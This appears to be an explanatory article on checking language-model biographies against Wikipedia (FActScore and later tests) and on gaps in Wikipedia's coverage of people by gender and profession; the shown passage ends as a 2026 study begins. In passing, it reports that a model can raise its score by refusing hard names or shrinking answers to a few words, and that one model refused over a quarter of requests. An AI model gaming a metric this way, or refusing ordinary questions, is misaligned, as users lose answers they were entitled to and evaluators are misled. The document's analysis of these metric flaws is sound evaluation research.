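# Wikipedia as ground truth for evaluating what language models say about people

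## How claims about a person are checked against Wikipedia

People use language models to find out about other people, and the answers read equally smoothly whether or not they are true. To measure how often they are true, researchers and developers often use Wikipedia as the answer key. They ask a model for a short biography of someone who has a Wikipedia article, break the biography into small statements, and check each statement against the article. The score is the percentage of statements that the article supports.

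*FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) gave this procedure the form that many later tests copy. Newer systems have long since replaced the ones it was first used to grade, but researchers were still using its prompts and answer key in 2026.

### A small example

Suppose a tester asks a language model about Odile Brankaert, a Belgian hydrologist invented for this example, and checks the answer against her Wikipedia article. Brankaert is the subject, and the article is the reference. The article gives her year of birth as 1951, describes her as a hydrologist, and dates her retirement from the university in Leuven to 2011. It contains nothing about family or sport. The model answers that Brankaert, born in 1951, is a hydrologist who taught in Leuven until 2014, has two daughters, and swam for Belgium at the Olympics. This answer contains five atomic claims, which are short statements that each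 carry one piece of information.

| Atomic claim | Content of the reference | Label | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in 1951 | Same year | Supported | True |
| Is a hydrologist | Same profession | Supported | True |
| Taught in Leuven until 2014 | Retired in 2011 | Refuted | False |
| Has two daughters | Nothing | Unverifiable | True |
| Swam at the Olympics | Nothing | Unverifiable | False |

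A claim is labeled "supported" if the reference states or implies it, "refuted" if the reference contradicts it, and "unverifiable" if the reference does not settle it. The support rate, S, is the share of claims that the reference supports, here two out of five, or 40%. True precision, p, is the share of claims that are true, here three out of five, or 60%. The test measures S, but its users want p, which they cannot work out from the article because it does not show whether the claims about the daughters and the swimming are true.

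FActScore and many of its successors use only two labels, so they mark both refuted and unverifiable claims as "not supported". The unverifiable claim about the two daughters then lowers the model's score as much as the wrong retirement date.

In an audit of claim labels, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) counted a claim as supported only if the evidence stated or clearly implied every part of it, including names, dates, numbers and places. Annotators rejected a claim if the evidence contradicted any part of it, and marked it undecided if the evidence covered only some parts. By those rules, "taught in Leuven from 1989 to 2011" would be undecided if the article gave only the year of retirement.

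### The 2023 study

Min and colleagues drew their people from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia, and kept only humans with a Wikipedia page. They sorted these people into four world regions by citizenship and five bands by fame, which they measured as the number of mentions in Wikipedia or the number of views of the person's page, whichever was larger. The lowest band held people with a count under 100, and the highest held people with 100,000 or more. They then drew 183 names, giving each of the twenty groups an equal chance. Drawing evenly from the bands is a sensible way to see how a model performs on obscure people, but the average score doesn't represent the people users typically ask about or the people Wikipedia typically covers.

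For every name, the researchers sent the prompt "Tell me a bio of [name]" to three systems. InstructGPT and ChatGPT were OpenAI models that answered from what they had learned in training. PerplexityAI combined a language model with a search engine. The researchers used a set of rules to find and set aside answers in which a system declined to write a biography.

Each biography was then split into atomic claims. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. InstructGPT produced a first list of claims for each biography, and human annotators corrected it, splitting claims further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. Biographies averaged 26 claims for InstructGPT, 35 for ChatGPT and 41 for PerplexityAI.

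Atomic claims are hard to define and to extract consistently. *Dissecting Atomic Facts* (Schmidt and Dennig, 2025) describes them as minimal, self-contained and independent, but still lists what makes a fact atomic as a question. Amatya and colleagues ran a later automatic splitter twice over the same answers and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. The number of claims is the denominator of an answer's score, S, so S can change slightly even when the answer does not.

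Min and colleagues paid freelance fact-checkers $15 to $25 an hour to look up each claim in the English Wikipedia and give it one of three labels. "Supported" had the same meaning as in the example above, but "Not-supported" covered both contradiction and lack of evidence. "Irrelevant" was for claims that did not answer the request or only elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim. For example, when asked about a John Estes, one system described the actor William Estes from the police drama *Blue Bloods*, and the fact-checkers marked those claims irrelevant.

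In symbols, the score is

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\,C \text{ supports } a\,]$$

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,\big]$$

Here M is the model, x is a request, y = M_x is the model's answer, A_y is the list of atomic claims in the answer, and C is the knowledge source. The square bracket in the upper line is 1 if C supports the claim and 0 otherwise. So f(y) is the fraction of claims in one biography that C supports, and FActScore is the average of those fractions over the requests the model did not refuse.

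| System | Refused to answer, % | Irrelevant, % | Not supported, % | Supported, % | FActScore, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5 | 14.0 | 43.2 | 42.3 | **42.5** |
| ChatGPT | 14.2 | 8.3 | 27.5 | 50.0 | **58.3** |
| PerplexityAI | 9.3 | 14.8 | 11.1 | 64.9 | **71.5** |

The last column is calculated from the ones before it. For ChatGPT, 50.0 divided by the 85.8% of requests that it answered gives 58.3. This calculation excludes refusals but counts irrelevant claims as failures. If Min and colleagues had also excluded irrelevant claims, ChatGPT would have scored about 65% and PerplexityAI about 85% on the same biographies and the same Wikipedia text, and the gap between them would have grown from 13 points to 21.

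ChatGPT declined 26 of the 183 requests, leaving 157 biographies. *TriQua* (2026) uses the same 157 to compare newer ways of splitting and checking claims. Leaving out refusals helps a model that declines the hard names and answers the easy ones. Brevity also helps, because the score measures how much of an answer is supported and ignores what the answer leaves out. Of the six models Amatya and colleagues compared, the one with the highest precision against Wikipedia had been trained with a method that shrank its biographies to about three words. Because of these problems, Min and colleagues recommended reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

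### Three assumptions, and the choice of Wikipedia

Min and colleagues listed three conditions under which the formula makes sense. One is that whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate. They had two people label a tenth of the data, and the pairs agreed on 96% of claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI. Agreement was high, but about 70% of the disagreements concerned claims that really were open to argument, such as whether Gerhard Fischer was an inventor. The title of his Wikipedia article includes "(inventor)", but Wikipedia also credits Alexander Graham Bell with a metal detector decades before Fischer's patent. Amatya and colleagues found lower agreement, with their two annotators agreeing on 78% of 300 claims. Their sample deliberately held as many rejected claims as accepted ones, which probably made it harder to label than an ordinary set of biographies.

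The formula also gives every claim the same weight. A birth year that is off by one lowers the score as much as an invented criminal conviction, which is hard to defend when the subject is a living person. Unlike FActScore, *Beyond Precision* (2026) weights facts by their importance.

Finally, pieces of information in the source must not conflict or overlap. Wikipedia mostly meets this condition, but not always. For example, Tim Fischer's term as Australian ambassador to the Holy See was listed as beginning in 2008 in one part of Wikipedia and in 2009 in another.

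These conditions all affect whether S is well defined. Treating S as p also requires the much stronger condition that the article contains every true claim a model might make and no false ones. Min and colleagues did not assume this, and when they searched the web for some of the rejected claims, they found that a few were true.

Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain objective and specific statements, and Wikipedia because its coverage of people is reasonably broad and consistent. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, chose Wikipedia for the "relatively consistent and high quality" of its articles. The whole encyclopedia is also free to download, and it normally has one page per person, so a checker knows in advance where to look. This helps because checking is slow. Even with Wikipedia as the agreed source, a professional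 needed about nine minutes per biography, and labelling all 505 biographies in the human study cost around $2,000.

### Replacing the fact-checkers with a program

At that price, testing every new model by hand would be too expensive, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version, which most users of FActScore run. It uses a snapshot of the English Wikipedia from 1 April 2023. A program splits the subject's page into short passages and retrieves the five that best match a given claim. It then gives a second language model these passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?". One variant adds a statistical test of how well text from Wikipedia predicts the words of the claim, and accepts the claim only if it passes both checks.

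The program retrieves passages only from the subject's own Wikipedia page, while the human fact-checkers it replaced could consult all of English Wikipedia.

Min and colleagues reported that the automatic scores came within two points of the human ones, but this holds for the best variant on each system, which was not always the same one. The combined method built on the LLaMA model missed the human score by 1.4 points for InstructGPT and 0.4 for ChatGPT, but by 9.9 for PerplexityAI. The comparison also uses averages, in which wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims can cancel out. Still, the program made large comparisons affordable. Min and colleagues ran it on 6,500 biographies of 500 more people, written by twelve models and by humans, and estimated that manual checking would have cost $26,000.

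Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the program with freely available models and applied it to biographies from the original study. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1% and 59.9% under the two original automatic versions and 50.1% under the new one. The biographies and the choice of Wikipedia as reference stayed the same, so the 23-point spread comes from differences in how the versions split and check claims. The ten models ranked in the same order under all three versions, except that GPT-4 and ChatGPT swapped the top two places under one of them. Rankings from such a test are therefore more reliable than any one model's percentage.

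### How support came to mean truth

Min and colleagues wrote that the truthfulness of a statement should depend on a particular source that its users consider trustworthy, and that they tested whether that source supported a claim, not whether the claim was "globally true or false". Other parts of the paper are less precise. The introduction, for example, calls commercial models "riddled with errors" based on the three scores, although a claim could miss the "Supported" label just because Wikipedia didn't cover the point.

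By November 2023, Tian and colleagues had dropped this qualification, calling the share of supported claims a "truthfulness score" and sorting claims into correct and incorrect ones. They also used the score to train models. They generated several biographies of each person, compared them in pairs, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. They reported that its rate of factual error in biographies was 58% lower than that of a standard chat model of the same size. Their method counts a claim as an error if the program finds no support for it in Wikipedia, so some of that improvement could come from models learning to leave out true details that Wikipedia lacks.

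More recently, in *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to meet a factuality level set by the user, such as 80% of the information being correct. They also determined correctness by checking claims against Wikipedia. At the strictest level, where everything in the answer must be correct, the model succeeded for 23.6% of people, compared with none before training. An entirely accurate biography would count as a failure if it included one detail that the person's Wikipedia article lacks.

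Amatya and colleagues still use 495 of FActScore's biography requests, but they call scores of this kind "mere proxies for factuality" and point out that a true claim without retrieved support gets the same label as a false one. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in 2025, it took only the requests from FActScore and had a model with web access mark the claims as true, false or unsure.

An evaluation can also use Wikipedia but keep the labels separate, which makes the choice of denominator hard to overlook. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs, applies a FActScore-style test to 500 Wikipedia subjects, not only people. For one small model, the articles supported 42% of the claims, contradicted 11%, and neither supported nor contradicted 47%. The model's score is therefore about 42% if the unresolved claims count against it and 79% if they are excluded. In the invented case of Odile Brankaert,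 the score is 40% or 67%, depending on the same choice.

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had OpenAI's gpt-5-mini write encyclopedia articles from memory about subjects of every kind, and checked a sample of them against Wikipedia. They used three labels to separate "contradiction from silence", in the words of the companion paper *LLMPEDIA* (2026). Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, refuted 1.2% and could not settle 30.5%. Saeed and Razniewski still called the supported share the "true rate". A reader who sees only that figure will probably conclude that nearly a third of the claims were false, although Wikipedia contradicted only about one in eighty.

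## Who has a Wikipedia article and who does not

The biography tests described so far start from people who have a Wikipedia article, and few people do. The English edition held 2,135,812 biographies on 20 June 2026, according to WikiProject Women in Red, a group of volunteers who write Wikipedia articles about women. Many of the subjects are dead, but even if all of them were alive, they would be only about one in 3,800 of the people on Earth.

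A group's article coverage is the share of its members who have a Wikipedia article. Coverage varies a lot between groups, partly because of how Wikipedia works and partly because of what newspapers, publishers and universities have put into print.

### How a person gets an article

A person has a Wikipedia article only if a volunteer wants to write one and other volunteers let it stand. They judge it mainly by notability. As Huq and Ciampaglia (2024) explain in *Survival of the Notable*, a person is notable if several reliable published sources, independent of that person, have covered him or her in depth. Someone can therefore be notable without being famous, or important but not notable because nobody has written about them. The rule follows from Wikipedia's ban on volunteers publishing their own research, since without published sources they would have nothing to write.

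Wikipedia has separate notability rules for some professions. Journalists rarely profile professors, so the guideline *Notability (academics)* offers other ways to qualify, such as a fellowship of a major scholarly society or a significant impact on the field. Editors sum it up as the "average professor test", in which they judge whether a researcher clearly stands out from the average one in the same field. Wikipedia presumes that anyone who has sat in a national or state legislature is notable, while a town councillor needs substantial press coverage. Athletes could once qualify just by playing at a high enough level. Since 2022, a sports biography has needed at least one source that covers the athlete in depth, and an entry in a statistics database doesn't count.

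These rules alone make article coverage uneven. A member of a state parliament qualifies by holding the seat, but a good headteacher qualifies only after journalists have written about them.

A person who meets the rules gets an article only if someone writes it. *Quality of Male and Female Medical Content on English-Language Wikipedia* cites surveys in which about 85% to 90% of editors identify as male. Being visible to potential writers seems to help. Spagert, İnal and Wolf surveyed 1,839 professors in Germany for a 2026 study, which Bayer and Czarking0 (2026) review in *Women in blue?*, a column in Wikipedia's community newspaper. Professional networking and social media activity predicted whether a professor had a page in the German Wikipedia, and press coverage had a small effect. The number of articles a professor had published and awards did not predict it.

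Other volunteers can then remove the article. They delete clear cases, such as vandalism or copied text, almost at once. There are separate procedures for unreferenced biographies of living people and for deletions that nobody is likely to oppose. Disputed cases go to public discussion at Articles for Deletion. After about a week, an administrator reads the arguments and keeps the article, deletes it, merges it into another article or replaces it with a link to one.

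### Counts by gender, country and profession

Women were the subjects of 20.38% of the English biographies in June 2026. The share was 15.5% when Women in Red started in 2015, as Smith recalls in *Celebrating a Milestone*, and it passed 20% in December 2024, with 408,183 biographies out of 2,040,570. By 14 March 2026, the Women in Red project page listed 430,722 out of 2,119,863. The net gain between these counts was 79,293 biographies, about 28% of them about women. That percentage is approximate because the counts came from different tools, but recent additions are clearly more balanced than the older biographies. The overall share moves slowly because two million of the biographies are older.

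Women's share of biographies is similar in other language editions. *Wikipédia à l'heure des innovations numériques* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia movement's blog Diff, reports that their share in the French edition rose from 14% in 2016 to 20% in 2024. Huq and Ciampaglia cite a range of 17% to 23% across seven large editions, including French.

Figures by country are much weaker. At a programming event in 2026, Clair Kronk built a tool that looks for bias in Wikidata, the database from which the FActScore study drew its names. Diff's *A look at a 2026 Wikimania Hackathon Project* (2026) reports that people from Iran, Egypt, China, India and Brazil made up 0.3% of the people in its data. These countries have about 40% of the world's population. (The post gives 18%, which is roughly India's share alone.) But the results come from samples of 500, and 0.3% of 500 is one or two people. Wikidata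 also lists people who have no Wikipedia article. The gap is probably real and large, but 0.3% is not a reliable measurement of it. *Sandi Toksvig backs Cambridge-linked project to address Wikipedia's gender gap* (2026) reports that the Oxford Internet Institute found a similar imbalance in 2013, with more coverage of Germany than of Africa and South America combined, though that comparison was not limited to biographies.

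These numbers describe only people who have Wikipedia articles, so they don't measure coverage. Measuring coverage also requires a list of the people who could have had an article. Universities publish such lists of their staff, so the best coverage figures by profession are for academics.

Adams, Brückner and Naslund (2019), in *Who Counts as a Notable Sociologist on Wikipedia?*, checked which of 2,978 sociologists at 96 American research universities had a Wikipedia article. Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar did the same for biology professors in a 2026 study, and Dolan (2026) reports their numbers in *Female biology professors are now more likely to have a Wikipedia page*.

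| | Sociologists | Biology professors |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the Wikipedia search | October 2016 | 2024 |
| People on the list | 2,978 | 5,825 |
| Men with an article | 16% | 7.5% |
| Women with an article | 7% | 9.4% |

About nine in ten professors at leading American universities had no article, even though Wikipedia has a separate, more generous notability rule for academics. Among the sociologists, 14% of white scholars had an article, compared with 7% of non-white scholars.

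### Comparing people of similar standing

Differences in professional standing explained only about half of the gender and racial gaps in Wikipedia's coverage of sociologists. The men on the list held more senior posts than the women and had more citations, and both count towards notability. Adams and colleagues therefore compared people with the same rank, years since the doctorate, departmental standing and h-index (an h-index of 10 means that ten of a scholar's publications have at least ten citations each). A woman's odds of having an article, meaning the chance of having one divided by the chance of not having one, were still 25% lower than a comparable man's, and a nonwhite scholar's odds were 28% lower than a comparable white scholar's.

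Both estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for women runs from 1% to 44% lower, so it only just excludes zero. But women may receive fewer citations than men for equally good work. If so, holding the h-index constant hides part of the disadvantage.

Wagner and colleagues (2016) compared the prominence of men and women who had Wikipedia articles. They measured prominence by the number of language editions with an article about the person and the number of Google results for the person's name. Women scored higher on average, and they concluded that women had to be more prominent than men to get an article. Adams and colleagues found the opposite among sociologists with articles, where the median h-index was 27 for men and 22 for women.

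Neither average shows where the bar for getting an article is. A club that admits anyone over 180 cm has the same limit for men and women, but its male members will be taller on average because more men are far above the limit. Finding the bar requires comparing how likely equally notable people are to have an article, including those without one. Adams and colleagues had a list that included people without articles, which Wagner and colleagues lacked.

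In Alvarez-Ponce and Iyengar's study of biologists, men were better covered until 2018, but by 2024 women were 25% more likely than men to have an article. Among full professors, 19.4% of women and 12.7% of men had one. When the study sorted the biologists into 13 groups by h-index, women were significantly more likely to have an article in the nine highest groups and about equally likely in the rest. Spagert and colleagues also found a female advantage in Germany, but only in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

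Adams and colleagues may still have been right about sociology in 2016, despite the reversal. Between the two studies, volunteers spent years writing about women scientists. Editors affiliated with Women in Red created 78 of the 163 biographies of women biologists that Wikipedia gained from 2015 on. A few dozen people with a shared interest can apparently change Wikipedia's coverage of a whole profession, so a figure from one field and year is a poor guide to other fields and years.

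#### Deletion

Articles about women might also be deleted more often than articles about men. For *Ms. Categorized*, Tripodi (2021) collected all 22,174 biographies of men and women that editors proposed for deletion on the English Wikipedia between January 2017 and February 2020. Women accounted for over 25% of the proposals each month, although their share of existing biographies only rose from 16.8% to 18.3%. Editors kept about 25% of the women's biographies and 17% of the men's. Tripodi treats a decision to keep an article as proof that its subject was notable, so the higher rate for women suggests that editors were too quick to judge women non-notable.

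Both numbers could have other explanations. New articles probably attract more deletion proposals than old ones, and women's share of new articles was likely well above their share of existing articles, as it was in 2024 to 2026. Comparing women's share of proposals with their share of existing articles would then exaggerate the difference. Articles about women could also be kept more often partly because they are better defended. Tripodi describes a program that alerts Women in Red members as soon as someone proposes one of their articles for deletion.

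Huq and Ciampaglia addressed timing by following biographies from creation to nomination and outcome, using all deletion discussions up to November 2023. They found that editors nominated women's biographies for deletion sooner than men's and took longer to reach a consensus to delete them. When editors merged one biography into another, they merged women's into men's more often than the reverse. This is stronger evidence than Tripodi's that editors give women's biographies extra scrutiny.

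It is less clear whether the scrutiny leads to the deletion of many articles about women. In 6,323 deletion discussions about academics, Adams and colleagues found that outcomes for women and men differed by no more than one percentage point. Martini (2024), in *Notable enough?*, studied the German Wikipedia in 2020 and found that editors questioned women's biographies more often but did not delete them more often. Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi disagree, based on 843 academics whose biographies were up for deletion from 2017 to 2020. They scored each person's online presence to imitate the quick web search that editors use (described in The Signpost, 2023). According to a summary of *"Too Soon" to Count?* by CITAP, their research centre, the score predicted whether white men's pages were kept, but women and people of colour were more likely to lose theirs even with an equal or greater presence.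 A raw comparison like that of Adams and colleagues would miss this if the women up for deletion were better known than the men. Still, only 17% of the academics in those 6,323 discussions were women, and most of the women without an article had never had one.

### Wikipedia's own gaps and inherited ones

The physicist Donna Strickland is the standard example of a woman missing from Wikipedia, and both sides of the debate over its coverage cite her case. She shared the Nobel Prize in Physics on 2 October 2018 for work she had published with Gérard Mourou in 1985. Mourou had had a Wikipedia article since 2005, but Strickland had none until about 90 minutes after the announcement.

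Editors had twice tried to create an article about Strickland. The first version was deleted within minutes in 2014. The reason recorded in the deletion log was copyright violation, as GreenMeansGo, Pössel and Troutman (2018) point out in *Wikipedia's Strickland affair*, though Tripodi presents the deletion as a judgment that Strickland wasn't notable enough. In March 2018 a newcomer submitted a draft, which the volunteer reviewer Bradv declined two months later for reasons he gives in *Strickland incident* (2018). The draft cited Strickland's own 1985 paper, a page by her university, and a biography by the Optical Society, of which she had been president. None of these was independent of her. Her fellowship of the society might have satisfied the rule for academics, but the only source for it was the society.

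On this account, Wikipedia inherited the gap from the press, which hadn't written about Strickland and so left volunteers little to cite. Katherine Maher, who then ran the Wikimedia Foundation, called Wikipedia "a mirror of the world's biases, not the source of them". GreenMeansGo also notes that of the 91 people who had won science Nobels since 2007, 12, including some men, had no article until their prize.

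In a separate part of the same piece, Pössel objects that, years before their prizes, several male laureates had articles that started out in worse shape than Strickland's rejected draft. Bradv, too, later wished he had taken a few minutes to look for better sources.

Beyond this one case, there is considerable evidence that Wikipedia inherits its gender imbalance from its sources. *Biographical articles in scientific literature* classified 190,350 biographical articles from scholarly journals and found that the share about women has been about 20% since the 1970s. That is almost exactly Wikipedia's figure, though Wikipedia's volunteers don't control these journals. Luo, Adams and Brueckner (2018), in *The Ladies Vanish?*, found that many notable women had already dropped out of the standard histories of American sociology. Historical figures add to the imbalance. In a database of notable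 people that Laouenan and colleagues built from several language editions of Wikipedia, women make up only 5% to 10% of those born in the 17th and 18th centuries.

In 2018 the same researchers estimated that at least 70,000 notable women were missing from Wikipedia. Adding them all to the roughly 1.5 million English biographies at the time would have raised the share of women only from about 18% to about 21%. Even with a higher estimate, most of the imbalance would remain.

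Wikipedia's coverage of women has gaps that its sources don't fully explain. Reagle and Rhue (2011) checked lists of notable people against the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Wikipedia. A woman's odds of being left out were 1.5 times a man's in *Britannica* and 2.5 times a man's in Wikipedia. Editors also sometimes overlook sources that exist. Tripodi describes the case of Lois K. Alexander Lane, who founded two museums of Black fashion. An editor moved the article about her out of the main encyclopedia, judging her not yet notable, although it cited seven independent sources, including the *Washington Post* and the Smithsonian.

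The biologists are the best evidence that volunteers can create or close a gap themselves. Coverage of women biologists overtook coverage of men within a few years, too quickly for changes in the press or universities to be the likely cause. So the overall ratio of one woman to four men mostly comes from outside Wikipedia, while differences between living people of similar standing depend much more on who chooses to write articles.

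If Wikipedia's volunteers have overlooked someone whom newspapers have covered, a tester can check a language model's answer against that coverage, but no other public source will help much if nobody has published anything about the person.

### What a test does with a person who has no article

Donna Strickland had no Wikipedia article on 1 October 2018, so a tester could not have checked a biography of her against Wikipedia. Two days later she had won the Nobel Prize in Physics and had an article, though the facts of her life before the prize were the same. A test needs a rule for handling people without articles, and the choice of rule can change the score more than the choice of model does.

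Evaluations usually leave out people who have no Wikipedia article, as Min and colleagues did. This is reasonable if the score is meant to cover only people who have articles, but it becomes a problem when someone quotes the score as the accuracy of a model's statements about people in general.

Suppose that a share q of the people users ask about have an article. Let p₁ be the model's average true precision for those people, and p₀ its average for everyone else. Counting each person equally, the average over all of them is

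$$p = q\,p_1 + (1-q)\,p_0$$

A test that leaves out people without a Wikipedia article can at best measure how accurate a model is about people who have one. Using its score for everyone assumes that the model is equally accurate about both groups. Suppose that 48% of people have an article, and that the model is accurate 90% of the time about them and 70% of the time about the rest. The test score would be 90%, but the average for everyone would be about 80%.

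Real users ask chatbots about subjects that Wikipedia lacks. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took names of people, places, companies, software and other things from one million chatbot conversations. They kept 7,917 names, and for 52% of them, the top ten Google results included no Wikipedia page. This probably overstates the gap a little, since a page can exist without reaching the top ten. The figure also covers all kinds of subjects, not only people. More recently, Saeed and Razniewski found that 56.7% of the subjects in LLMpedia had Wikipedia articles.

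Zhao and colleagues then had 15 models write a paragraph about each name and checked the claims against the collected web pages. To compare subjects with and without a Wikipedia page, they passed an answer only if the web pages supported every claim in it. All eight models in that comparison did worse on subjects without a Wikipedia page, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had the largest drops. People were also among the hardest subjects. Only two of the 15 models had more than 90% of their claims about people supported, and one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, refused to answer for over a quarter of all names.

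These scores are out of date, but later models could plausibly show the same drop, because a person without an article usually has less written about them for a model to learn from. Part of the drop may also come from the checking, since more true claims will go unsupported if the web pages about an obscure subject are few and thin. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the rejected claims of three models for 50 names and found that 19% to 27% of them were not real mistakes. They did not report that rate separately for subjects with and without a Wikipedia page. They had also removed names with several meanings and names for which they found no usable web page, which probably excluded the most obscure people.

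A tester can instead keep people without an article and mark every claim about them as unsupported, which amounts to setting p₀ to zero. In the invented example above, the score falls from 90% to 43%, although seven in ten claims about those people are true. This is easy to do by accident, because a program that finds no page has no passages to give the checking model, and if it has only two labels, it marks every claim "not supported". A careful, accurate answer about a private person then scores the same as a made-up one. The model being tested could protect its score only by refusing to answer, since the average excludes refusals.

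#### Checking against a namesake

The program may also find a page about a different person with the same name. Suppose that Odile Brankaert, the invented hydrologist from the earlier example, shares a name with a dentist in Ghent who has no article, and a user asks about the dentist. If the model describes the dentist correctly, the program compares the answer with the hydrologist's page and rejects nearly all of it, whereas a mistaken description of the hydrologist can score 100% because the page supports every claim.

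Language models can mix up people who share a name even when each has an article. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) collected 500 names from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list articles with the same title. Each name was shared by 4.6 subjects on average. They gave several models Wikipedia passages that often covered more than one person with the same name, and asked for a biography. One model wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to an American football figure. Some article about a Dick Hanley supports each claim, so the biography received a FActScore of 100% even though no such man existed.

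D-FActScore is a modified procedure meant to catch such cases. The checker groups the claims that an ordinary reader would take to be about one individual. For each group, it picks the Wikipedia page that fits best and checks all the claims against that page alone. In the Hanley example, either the birth claim or the death claim now fails. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models using both procedures.

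| Model | FActScore, % | D-FActScore, % |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 |
| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 |

The last two models switch places in the ranking. Llama copied more sentences straight from the passages, so more of its claims counted as supported, while Tulu was better at telling the people apart. The names were chosen to be ambiguous, so the gaps would be smaller for an ordinary list of people. The reversal still matters because testers often trust the ranking of models even when they doubt the percentages.

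D-FActScore does not solve this problem for the dentist, because it looks for the best match among the pages it has. If only the hydrologist has a page, that page is the best match. The checker would need a way to reject every page when none is about the right person. Outside Wikipedia, it would also have to work out which documents are about the same person. Chiang and Lee give the example of a computer science doctoral student who has no article. A checker might find a LinkedIn profile and several publication lists under the student's name, but it would have to establish that they concern the same person before using any of them to check a claim.

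## True claims that Wikipedia does not contain

Even when a person has a Wikipedia article and a unique name, the article leaves out most of what is true about them. Odile Brankaert's article, for example, doesn't mention her two daughters. These gaps lower a model's score more when more of its claims are true but missing from the article, and a short formula gives the size of the effect.

### How missing facts change the score

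Suppose a model makes N claims and a share p of them is true. That gives pN true claims and (1 − p)N false ones. Claim coverage, c, is the share of the true claims that the article supports, so the article supports pcN true claims. The false-credit rate, e, is the share of the false claims that the article supports anyway, for instance because it contains the same mistake. That adds (1 − p)eN supported claims. Adding the two amounts and dividing by N gives the support rate:

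$$S = pc + (1-p)e$$

If 80 of 100 claims are true, c = 0.5 and e = 0.05, the article supports 40 of the true claims and one of the 20 false ones. The test gives 41%, about half the true precision of 80%. In Brankaert's case, the article supports two of the three true claims and neither of the false ones, so S is 0.6 × 2/3, or 40%.

When a model is mostly right, facts missing from Wikipedia distort its score far more than errors in Wikipedia do. In the example with 100 claims, raising c by 0.1 would add eight points to the score, while raising e by 0.1 would add only two. Improvements in the model also look smaller than they are. If the model went from 80 true claims to 90 and nothing else changed, the score would rise from 41% to 45.5%.

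(The formula is exact for claims counted in a single pool. FActScore averages over biographies, so a claim in a short biography weighs more than one in a long biography. The formula still holds if p, c and e use the same weights.)

If c and e were the same for every model, the scores would be too low but would still rank the models correctly. But c also depends on the model, because it is a share of that model's true claims. One model may mostly state birthplaces, professions and offices held, which an encyclopedia is likely to contain. Another may add early jobs, family and remarks from interviews. Suppose the first model makes fewer true claims, 70 out of 100, but Wikipedia contains 90% of those 70.

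| | More truthful model | More encyclopedic model |
|---|---|---|
| True claims out of 100 | 80 | 70 |
| Claim coverage, c | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| True claims supported | 40 | 63 |
| False claims supported (e = 0.05) | 1 | 1.5 |
| Score | 41% | 64.5% |

The less truthful model scores more than 23 points higher. It would still score higher with coverage below 90%, as long as Wikipedia supported more than about 56% of its true claims.

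### Why articles leave out true facts

The most ordinary reason Wikipedia leaves out a true claim is length. Its articles are summaries, so editors drop details that are true and published but not important enough. Language models sometimes include more detail. In the tests by Min and colleagues, GPT-4's biographies averaged 61 claims, and a two- or three-paragraph article about a minor politician can hardly include them all.

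Other facts are missing because editors lack a source or the time to use one. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) surveys the same problem in knowledge bases (databases of facts, such as Wikidata). In knowledge bases, as in Wikipedia, the sources are incomplete, some sources exist only in print or on web pages that nothing links to, and contributors have limited time. The survey gives no example of a gap in a real knowledge base, because readers of the researchers' earlier papers kept filling the gaps listed in those papers.

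Wikipedia articles leave out most negative facts, since nobody could write down everything a person has not done. If a model correctly states that someone never held public office, that person's article will rarely confirm it.

It is often unclear what a complete account of a person would contain. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein's hobbies, which included playing the violin, but it's unclear whether going for walks and eating chocolate also count. Claim coverage avoids this difficulty because it counts only claims that a model has made. To estimate c, a tester therefore needs to find out which of those claims are true, but doesn't need a list of all the facts about the person.

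#### The policy on living people

Wikipedia also deliberately excludes some true claims. Its policy on biographies of living persons, as of May 2024, covers anyone born in the previous 115 years unless a reliable source has confirmed their death. Editors must immediately delete contentious statements, even flattering ones, that have poor sources or none. They may not rely on trial transcripts, or on public records that show details such as a person's date of birth, home value or traffic citations. A tabloid story isn't enough by itself, and neither is a self-published blog, unless the subject wrote it.

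Good sources don't guarantee inclusion either, because the policy requires more than a reliable source for personal information. If a person is little known, editors should include only material relevant to that person's notability. They give a full date of birth only if reliable sources have published it widely or the subject evidently doesn't mind, and they give only the year if the subject complains or is barely notable. They can name relatives if the sources are reliable and the names help readers understand the subject, but the policy favours leaving them out. If someone who is not a public figure is accused of a crime, editors must seriously consider omitting the accusation until there is a conviction. Under these rules, Brankaert's daughters would probably stay out of her article even if a local newspaper had once mentioned them.

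A language model may have learned facts that Wikipedia omits from a court record, a local newspaper or a colleague's blog. If it repeats them, a Wikipedia-based test with two labels treats them the same as invented claims. The resulting score mixes accuracy with discretion and measures both poorly, even if the penalty usefully deters models from volunteering private details.

### How much is missing

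In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published a paper that directly compared Wikipedia with the wider web as evidence for checking claims. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and five versions of it that they had trained with different methods to make answers more factual. All six models wrote biographies in response to FActScore's requests. A program extracted the checkable claims, and a language model checked each one against ten web search results. The same language model then checked the same claims against passages from the subject's Wikipedia article. They limited the comparison to 489 requests for which the subject had an article and all six models had given an answer.

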